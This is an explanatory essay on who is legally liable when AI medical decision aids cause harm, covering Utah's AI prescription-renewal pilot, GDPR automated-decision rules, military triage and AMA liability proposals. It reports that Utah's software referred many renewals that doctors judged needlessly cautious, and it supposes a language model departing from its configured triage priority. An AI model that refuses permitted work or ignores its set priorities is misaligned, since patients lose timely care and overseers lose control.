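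The man would have to argue that the software should refer everyone with any retinopathy. The maker could reply that eye specialists generally accept yearly checks for mild disease and that the FDA reviewed the threshold. The man would probably lose, but the maker would first have to defend its choice. If the software had missed severe disease, the maker's promise would help him much more, particularly if the maker's contract with the clinic repeated it. The clinic would still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as testing an unsuitable patient or losing the referral.

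Not every AI company has been as willing to accept liability. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for AI agents (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said health care providers remain liable in most states.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

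The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the signed contract. It reduces the amount of review in three phases:

1. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. A doctor reviews every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
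3. Doctors then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason will no longer apply once the first phase ends.

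#### Early results

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. The software referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

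These percentages mean that for every 1,000 requests, the software referred about 87 patients unnecessarily and recommended about 65 renewals that the first doctor wasn't ready to approve. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some of the 87 a delay, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned. How to balance unnecessary referrals against those renewals is a value choice. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes state officials who call overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The contract mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for referring a case but doesn't give their values.

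#### Who would answer for the threshold?

Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. The drug can raise potassium to a dangerous level, so doctors usually order a blood test about once a year. Her last test was 14 months ago. Some doctors would renew the prescription and ask her to book a test, while others would insist on the test first. Suppose also that Doctronic has tuned its software to renew in such cases. Her potassium rises until her heart stops, and she dies.

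Utah has given up some of its power to discipline those involved, but it hasn't restricted her family's right to sue. Under the contract, the state won't act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreed terms. It also won't discipline a doctor who had no direct contact with the patient merely for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal. Patients keep all their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices that signed. Utah can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

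At first, Doctronic accepted more liability in its public statements than in its terms of service. Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had a malpractice policy covering the AI, which would hold it to the same legal standards as a doctor. An insurance policy can't do that, because it only pays for liability that the law already imposes. In March, Mello (2026) noted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the system. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot.

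By November 2026, Doctronic's *Terms of Service* had made it much clearer whom patients could sue. Every renewal now goes out under the name of a doctor from an affiliated medical group, whether or not that doctor reviews it. The patient has a doctor-patient relationship with the named doctor, and each renewal counts as that doctor practising medicine. The company's old disclaimers no longer apply to renewals, but its liability can't exceed the limits of the relevant insurance, and the terms don't state those limits. Patients also have to resolve most disputes in private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, and a dispute about the threshold could end without any court ruling on it.

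The woman's family can therefore establish that the named doctor owed her a duty. Breach is harder to establish, because the doctor never saw the request. An arbitrator might treat the renewal as the doctor's own decision and ask whether competent doctors would have made it. Some would have, so the claim might fail. The arbitrator might instead ask whether the doctor was careful in allowing the software to issue renewals under her protocol. That seems the better question, because allowing this was the only decision she made. If she had studied the threshold and found it reasonable, she would have a good defence. If Doctronic had relaxed it without telling her, she would be answering for the company's value choice, and the family would have a stronger claim against the company for negligent design. This is all inference, since nobody appears to have brought such a claim.

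Mello also warns about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it received at adoption. A new threshold is easy to overlook because the list of drugs and the steps of the process stay the same. The problem could soon extend beyond Doctronic. By October 2026, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), and the state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

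### Review that exists only on paper

The named doctor in Utah may have no part in an individual renewal. Elsewhere, a clinician formally approves each output but has no time to consider it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 payment requests they denied with a computer's help.

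*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible when she confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion. That makes sense if she has the time and information to disagree. If she has neither, the patient can sue her, but her approval does nothing to protect the patient. She may be negligent for signing off, but the organisation that expected hundreds of approvals an hour made the more important decision, so a claim against it should be stronger.

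Reviewing a sample of cases can show whether the system works well overall, but it does little for the individual patient. In the third phase in Utah, the woman's renewal would have at most a one-in-ten chance of review, possibly after she had already taken the drug. A reviewer who saw it might also approve it, since renewing was one of the acceptable options. To examine the threshold, reviewers would need to look at how the software had handled borderline cases as a group.

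### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law can apply its rules on automated decisions even when a human formally makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After a lender refused her credit, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions.

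The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid the rule by saying it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

In a clinical equivalent, a vendor's online service would score A and B, and a clinician would click "approve" and almost never disagree. If the same reasoning applied, the score would be the decision, and the vendor could not claim that the clinician had made it. The GDPR allows automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent, so without such a law the hospital would need a clinician who really decides. Where the GDPR allows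 an automated decision, the patient can ask for a human to intervene. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, which for B would presumably include counting life-years.

The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. Frequent agreement with the aid proves little in easy cases, because the clinicians would have reached the same answer alone. Decisions that depend on values are a better test, because clinicians deciding alone often disagree about them. If a hospital's clinicians would split 60 to 40 on such cases but accept the aid's recommendation 98% of the time, the aid is probably determining the outcome.

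The ruling concerned loans, and the court doesn't appear to have applied it to medical triage. It would also help a living patient more than it would help B's family, because the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". American law has no general equivalent, but since 2025 California has required a licensed professional, not an AI, to make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

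### Blaming the software or licensing it

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the vendor, a hospital that changes the aid's instructions and a clinician who uses it. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else.

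The law would help B's family most if the aid had departed from its setting. Suppose the hospital had configured it to save the most lives, but the language model began to favour younger patients for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The vendor couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had done this on its own. If the hospital had instead configured the aid to count life-years, it would have no reason to use that defence. It would argue that its choice was reasonable, which the law still allows. In either case, the family would have to prove negligence or a defect.

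Another proposal is to license the software itself. Utah's slides list "physician licensure" among the models under study. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, also sees a need for a licensing framework. He argues that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and need common standards.

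In November 2026, the American Medical Association rejected the idea of AI as a licensed physician in a policy announced as "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". A state could ignore the policy, because the AMA doesn't make law. But even if a state licensed the software, its medical board could only suspend it to prevent further harm, and the company would still have to pay any compensation.

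A licence also wouldn't settle which values are acceptable. Boards license doctors who would choose A and doctors who would choose B, so patients encounter both. But one licensed system with one setting could make the same choice in every hospital that used it. A board would therefore have to approve the setting, leave it to each hospital, or require the system to refer such cases to a person. Only the last option would restore a clinician whose judgment a court could test.

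### Battlefield triage

Developers of military medical aids have gone furthest in copying a chosen person's values, notably in DARPA's In the Moment programme. Injured patients also have the least chance of suing in military medicine. An army unit might use an aid that ranks casualties without a medic's review. If the unit's commanders have set it to favour soldiers who can return to duty soonest, it could rank a sergeant with a shattered leg last, and he could lose the leg because of the delay.

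In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the federal government for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service". One claimant had undergone an army operation, and a later surgeon found a towel in his abdomen. The rule therefore covers medical negligence, and it would bar the sergeant from suing the government no matter who chose the setting. The Court declined to reconsider *Feres* in 2025. The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country, so a civilian whom the aid ranked last would face similar obstacles.

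Congress created a limited alternative in 2019. Service members can ask the Department of Defense to compensate them for malpractice by its medical staff, and normally have two years to file. The department decides the claim, and the claimant can appeal within the department but not to a court. The process covers care in permanent military hospitals and clinics, but not in the field, at an aid station or on a ship, so it excludes the sergeant's claim. Even in a military hospital, the claimant has to show negligence by a health care provider, which would be difficult if software had made the decision alone.

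The sergeant could instead sue the company that built the aid. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. If the army had specified that the aid should prioritise an early return to duty, this defence would probably defeat a claim that the priority was wrong. It would not protect the company if the aid had ignored that priority and ranked the sergeant last for some other reason, because the aid would not have conformed to the specifications.

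The officer who chose the setting could face military discipline if the choice broke the law or an order. That would not compensate the sergeant, but he could receive disability benefits, which do not depend on anyone being at fault.

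## Where could a harm have no one to answer for it?

The sergeant may have nobody to sue, because the law protects the government and often its contractors. Civilian patients don't face those barriers, but some could still have nobody to hold to account, or only the wrong person. Most of the ways this could happen with a value setting also exist when people decide without software.

### A careful choice that costs a life

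Suppose the hospital compared the alternatives, tested the life-years setting, told its staff about it and used correct survival figures. A gets the bed and B dies. If enough doctors accept life-years as a basis for triage, the clinician and the hospital were probably not negligent, and an aid that worked as described was probably not defective. B's family would then receive nothing. This is an inference, because no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

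The family would also receive nothing if a doctor had chosen A without any software. In the early 1960s, a Seattle committee made up mostly of laypeople decided which patients with kidney failure got the few dialysis places. It considered their dependants, their jobs and whether they went to church. Patients it turned down usually died. Congress largely ended the need for such choices in 1972, when it extended Medicare to dialysis patients.

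B's family might still want to know why B did not get the bed, and a hospital with a written setting can explain that better than a doctor who decided in a hurry. But the aid is worse for patients like B in one way, because under a single setting they never get the bed over someone like A, whereas they would on some nights if several doctors were deciding.

### What a family could prove

Even if the hospital was careless, the family still has to prove causation. Assuming the bed never harms anyone, it would have saved 54% of the patients like B who die without it (0.35/0.65), but only 27% of those like A (0.20/0.75). Only B's family gets above the 50% needed to prove causation, so the aid's setting affects who could sue as well as who gets the bed. If the aid is set to count lives, A loses the bed and A's family can't prove causation, however careless the hospital was.

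B's family has little margin. If B's chance of survival without the bed had been 40% instead of 35%, the figure would be exactly 50% and they would lose. Assuming that the bed never harms anyone lowers their figure. If, out of every 100 patients like B, intensive care killed 5 who would otherwise have lived, it would have to save 40 of the 65 who would otherwise have died to reach the same overall survival rate, and the figure would rise to 62%.

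Courts don't all do this calculation the same way. In *Fulton v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2002), a late diagnosis of cervical cancer had cut a woman's chance of survival from 85% to between 60% and 65%. A Michigan appeal court subtracted one figure from the other and rejected the claim because the difference was below 50 percentage points. B's 35 points would also fall below that threshold. Michigan Supreme Court justices criticised the method in 2010.

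The causation rule can leave even an obvious mistake without a remedy. Suppose the hospital had decided to count up to 20 further years of life, which gives the bed to A, but a technician typed 15, which gives it to B. If this happened to 100 patients like A, 75 would die, and about 20 of those would have survived if given the bed. Everyone could agree that the mistake had killed about 20 people, but no family could show that their relative was one of them. A doctor's mistakes can have the same result, but an aid repeats its mistake in every similar case until somebody notices.

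#### Loss of chance

About half of US states reduce this problem by treating the lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had failed to investigate a patient's stomach complaints properly, and the patient died of stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was negligent, and valued the full loss from his death at $875,000. His family received 37.5% of that sum, or $328,125, along with damages for his suffering. Under this approach, A's family could claim 20% of the full loss, because the bed would have raised A's chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

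The rule also changes which setting is cheaper for a careless hospital. Suppose courts find the hospital negligent whichever setting it used, and the full award for a death is one unit for each additional year the patient could have expected to live. Real awards are more complicated, but this formula makes the effect easy to see.

| | Life-years setting: B loses the bed | Lives setting: A loses the bed |
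|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patient dies | 65% | 75% |
| Award under the ordinary rule | 10 | 0 |
| Average cost per decision | 6.5 | 0 |
| Award if the state also compensates lost chances | 10 | 20% of 40 = 8 |
| Average cost per decision | 6.5 | 6 |

Under the ordinary rule, a hospital that wanted only to avoid paying damages would choose the lives setting for patients like these. Where courts also compensate lost chances, the two settings would cost the hospital nearly the same. B's award doesn't change, because B's family can already prove causation under the ordinary rule.

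Claimants must still prove breach under loss-of-chance rules. If the hospital carefully chose an acceptable setting, every award in the table falls to zero.

English courts have rejected claims for loss of chance in cases of this kind, so A's family would lose there as well. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a lump under a man's arm as harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two.

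In Germany the seriousness of the breach matters more. Courts usually require near-certain proof of causation, so even B's family would probably fail. But after a gross error in treatment, the burden of proof moves to the doctor or hospital, who must normally show that a causal link is extremely unlikely. A 27% probability is too high for that, so both families could then succeed.

### A value source who owes nothing

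The senior colleague probably owed B no duty if the hospital simply trained its aid on her old decisions. People whose values influence a doctor are rarely liable for what the doctor does. If a consultant teaches her trainees to favour younger patients, and one of them later gives a bed to A instead of B, nobody would expect B's family to sue the consultant. The trainee has adopted the view and can defend it or change her mind.

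An aid can copy the colleague without her knowledge, and it may copy her badly. That is new, but the family could still sue the hospital, because it decided to copy her. The danger is that the hospital relies on her reputation and never asks how she weighs one patient against another, so it adopts her priorities without knowing what they are. A court could reasonably regard that as a failure by the hospital, whereas making the colleague pay would mainly discourage doctors from taking part.

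### Blame that falls on the clinician

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a valve had stuck open, and the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it.

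Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, call a clinician who takes the blame in this way a "liability sink", much like Giorgetti and colleagues' "liability sponge". They explain why patients in England would usually prefer to sue the clinician. A product claim requires expensive evidence of a defect, and the law may not even treat the software as a product. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and her employer has to pay if she loses. The first author, who is head of clinical AI at an English hospital trust, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

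A clinician who pays damages in England can claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act, but she must show that the developer is also liable. The developer may also have excluded such claims by contract. Even if her employer pays everything, the court has still found her at fault. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and may find it harder to recover if nobody can explain the AI's mistake.

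Lawton and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors, so a value setting changes this argument somewhat. If A was an acceptable choice, the clinician who followed the aid probably has a good defence. But she may still face a lawsuit, a complaint or a settlement over a priority she did not choose, and the experiments with mock jurors suggest that defence may not fully protect her. Medical boards are another risk. Law360 reports that Glenn Cohen, one of the scholars behind the ovarian cancer table, was surprised by how much emphasis the Federation of State Medical Boards placed on physicians in its AI guidance. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

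Junior doctors and nurses already take the blame for staffing levels and protocols that others chose. A hidden value setting makes this worse because the clinician may not know there was a choice to object to. Lawton and colleagues suggest replacing the recommendation with predictions for each option. In the bed example, the screen would show how much the bed would raise each patient's chance of survival, and the clinician would decide how to weigh the figures, so her responsibility would match her control. But patients' chances would again depend on who was on duty.

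### A setting that nobody recorded

Suppose the hospital updated the aid a week after B's death and kept no copy of the old setting. B's family knows only that the aid recommended A, either because of the setting or because of a wrong survival estimate. The family would hold the hospital mainly responsible if the setting was the cause, and the developer if the estimate was.

Doctors often fail to record their reasons too, but a lawyer can question them later. Language models describe their own priorities poorly, and the version that produced the recommendation may no longer exist. The family might then be unable to prove a claim even if somebody was clearly at fault. Cohen warns in Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, and that hospitals and developers may blame each other. Michelle Mello, who worked on the same report, thinks courts are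 well equipped to resolve such issues. She may well be right about the legal doctrines, but a court can't reconstruct the aid's settings if nobody saved them.

### Is there a "responsibility gap"?

Philosophers have argued about a broader version of this problem since 2004, when Andreas Matthias published "The responsibility gap". His premise was that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that its maker didn't write and can't predict. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine can't be blamed either. In The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* (2023), Matthias says that things nobody is held responsible for already happen every day, and that AI is set to add to them. He thinks closing the gap means confronting large technology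 companies and people rich enough to ignore the rules.

Some critics deny that the gap exists. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* treats moral responsibility as flexible enough to cover new technology. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, locate the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in the technology. Kiener (2025) accepts that AI creates a serious difficulty but thinks "gap" is the wrong word. In his view, many people are responsible for the same harm, and the hard part is dealing with so many of them.

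Others accept that gaps exist but are less worried about them. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes this group from the sceptics. John Danaher, one of the group, has argued that a gap can be welcome when every option is tragic, because leaving the choice to a machine spares people a heavy moral and psychological burden. A clinician who has to choose between patients A and B might be grateful for that. But if the hospital chose the machine's value setting, its staff had already made the tragic choice months earlier, when they did not have to look at either patient.

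A deliberate choice of values seems to narrow Matthias's gap. If the hospital enters "life-years" into an aid that uses explicit arithmetic, it knows and can change what the aid will count, and it can foresee that someone like B will lose a bed. The hospital therefore meets both of Matthias's conditions, knowledge and control, for the priority, even if nobody fully understands how the aid estimates survival.

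The choice narrows the gap less when a language model has to follow the setting, because Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that a stated priority sometimes moves a model's decisions the wrong way. If B lost the bed because of such a failure, the hospital could fairly say it had not chosen that result, but it would still be responsible for relying on a model it had not tested well enough. Copying a colleague from her past decisions raises a similar problem, because the hospital may not know what she would decide for a kind of patient she never saw.

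Naming a chooser also doesn't make the chooser legally liable. The hospital can be fully morally responsible for B's death, explain its reasons and still legally owe the family nothing. Kiener's description fits the bed example better than Matthias's, since the vendor, the hospital, the colleague and the clinician all contributed to the result.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The division is useful here because the two problems need different solutions. Better records can fix an unrecorded setting, which is mainly a problem of knowledge, but records alone would not give control to a clinician who answers for a setting she could not change.

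### The American Medical Association's proposals

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) released a liability framework on 29 October 2026. Vaidya explains that the AMA wants developers and hospitals to share responsibility because physicians can't be expected to protect patients from AI harm when so much of the development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets the indemnity clauses vendors put in their contracts.

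According to Tanner, the AMA wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm. That works well for mistakes. The developer is best placed to correct a bad survival estimate, and the hospital to notice that a technician typed the wrong ceiling. It works less well for a deliberate choice between lives and life-years, because when there is only one bed, nobody can prevent the harm and the hospital can only change which patient suffers it. The principle could still make the hospital responsible for explaining the setting, but it gives no reason to call an acceptable setting wrongful.

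In November the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

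In HealthExec's *Medical staff must have a say in what AI is adopted*, the AMA called it "untenable" that medical staff answer for what happens to patients without always having a say in which AI their hospital uses. The complaint is reasonable, but protecting clinicians from liability could make things worse for patients. In many cases, the family also relies on the claim against the clinician to hold the hospital liable, because vicarious liability depends on a negligent employee. A law that removed this claim would need to put another one in its place.

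The November proposal does that for "errors", but the life-years setting isn't an error. B's family could therefore lose one possible defendant without gaining another. Protection could also give a clinician less reason to look at the patient, if approving everything on the screen counted as using the aid as intended. A narrower law could protect her from claims about a setting her hospital imposed but keep her liable for ignoring the patient.

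An older AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, is better suited to value settings. It would assign "all applicable liability" to whoever mandates the use of AI, whether or not there was an error. The policy would clearly apply to a hospital that forced its staff to follow the life-years setting. But if the setting is lawful and the hospital chose it carefully, there may be no "applicable" liability to assign.

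Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while the device makers' trade group wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Sharing the cost

Common enterprise liability would treat the companies behind a product as one defendant. The law professor David Vladeck proposed it for self-driving cars in 2014, so that an injured person would not have to work out which company's component had failed. For a decision aid, the enterprise could include the developer, the vendor and perhaps the hospital. B's family could sue them together, and the defendants would later divide any damages among themselves.

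This would help most if B lost the bed because of an error that nobody can trace, such as one that might lie in either the language model or the vendor's software. But a careful vendor could end up paying for a hospital's reckless setting, and sharing the cost might make each party less careful. The law would also still have to define what triggers payment. If the enterprise had to pay whenever a patient died after losing a bed, it would owe B's family under one setting and A's family under the other.

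Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem, that a company may have too little money to pay a judgment. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to pool their risks, with premiums based on the expected cost of claims. That could make a clinician less afraid of using the aid, but B's family would still get nothing if nobody was liable for the setting.

An insurer could also influence the setting. In a state with the ordinary causation rule, the lives setting costs less in claims for patients like A and B, so an insurer might charge a lower premium for it. The insurer would then be helping to choose the setting, for reasons unrelated to which patient should get the bed.

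No-fault compensation would let a family receive money without proving negligence. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, and people it covers generally can't also sue for compensation. The scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment, including some failures to treat, but the law excludes an injury that is "solely attributable to a resource allocation decision". B's death under a correctly applied life-years setting would probably be excluded. If the aid had underestimated B's chance of survival, the family could argue that the death was not due solely to the allocation.

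A country could remove the exclusion, but then every shortage of beds, organs or drugs would produce claims. Somebody would also have to decide whether B died from losing the bed or from the illness that made B need it. A more affordable scheme might pay only when an aid departed from its recorded setting or used seriously wrong figures. A payment alone would leave the family without an explanation of why B lost the bed. New Zealand has a separate commissioner who investigates patients' complaints, and a no-fault scheme for decision aids would need something similar.

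### A signed record

A cheaper remedy is to make hospitals record who chose a setting and why. The AMA's general advice, in Justice (2025), in *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, is to settle accountability before introducing a tool. For a value setting, the record could contain:

- the setting in plain words, with any numbers or instructions that the aid uses
- the value source, and whether that person agreed to the use
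- the people who approved the setting, their reasons and any objections
- the results of test cases, including ones in which lives and life-years conflict
- the dates on which the setting was active, and the software version

The aid would also need to log the active setting with every recommendation. Existing proposals come close to requiring this. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes an AMA policy calling for auditable data on a tool's safety and efficacy, but a hospital could provide all of that data without revealing that its aid counts life-years.

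Hospitals have a reason to resist, because a family could use the record against them, as it could use a committee's minutes. They might give vague reasons such as "clinical appropriateness", or keep the vendor's preset values and claim that nobody chose them. A law could deal with the second tactic by treating a hospital that keeps a preset value as having chosen it. Vague reasons are harder to prevent, but the test cases would at least show what the aid does.

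The signature could create another liability sink if a hospital asks a junior manager to sign for a decision that its executives made. The person who signs should therefore have the authority to change the setting or switch off the aid. When that person leaves, a successor should have to review the setting and sign for it. Otherwise, the hospital could keep using a former employee's choice that nobody there is prepared to defend.
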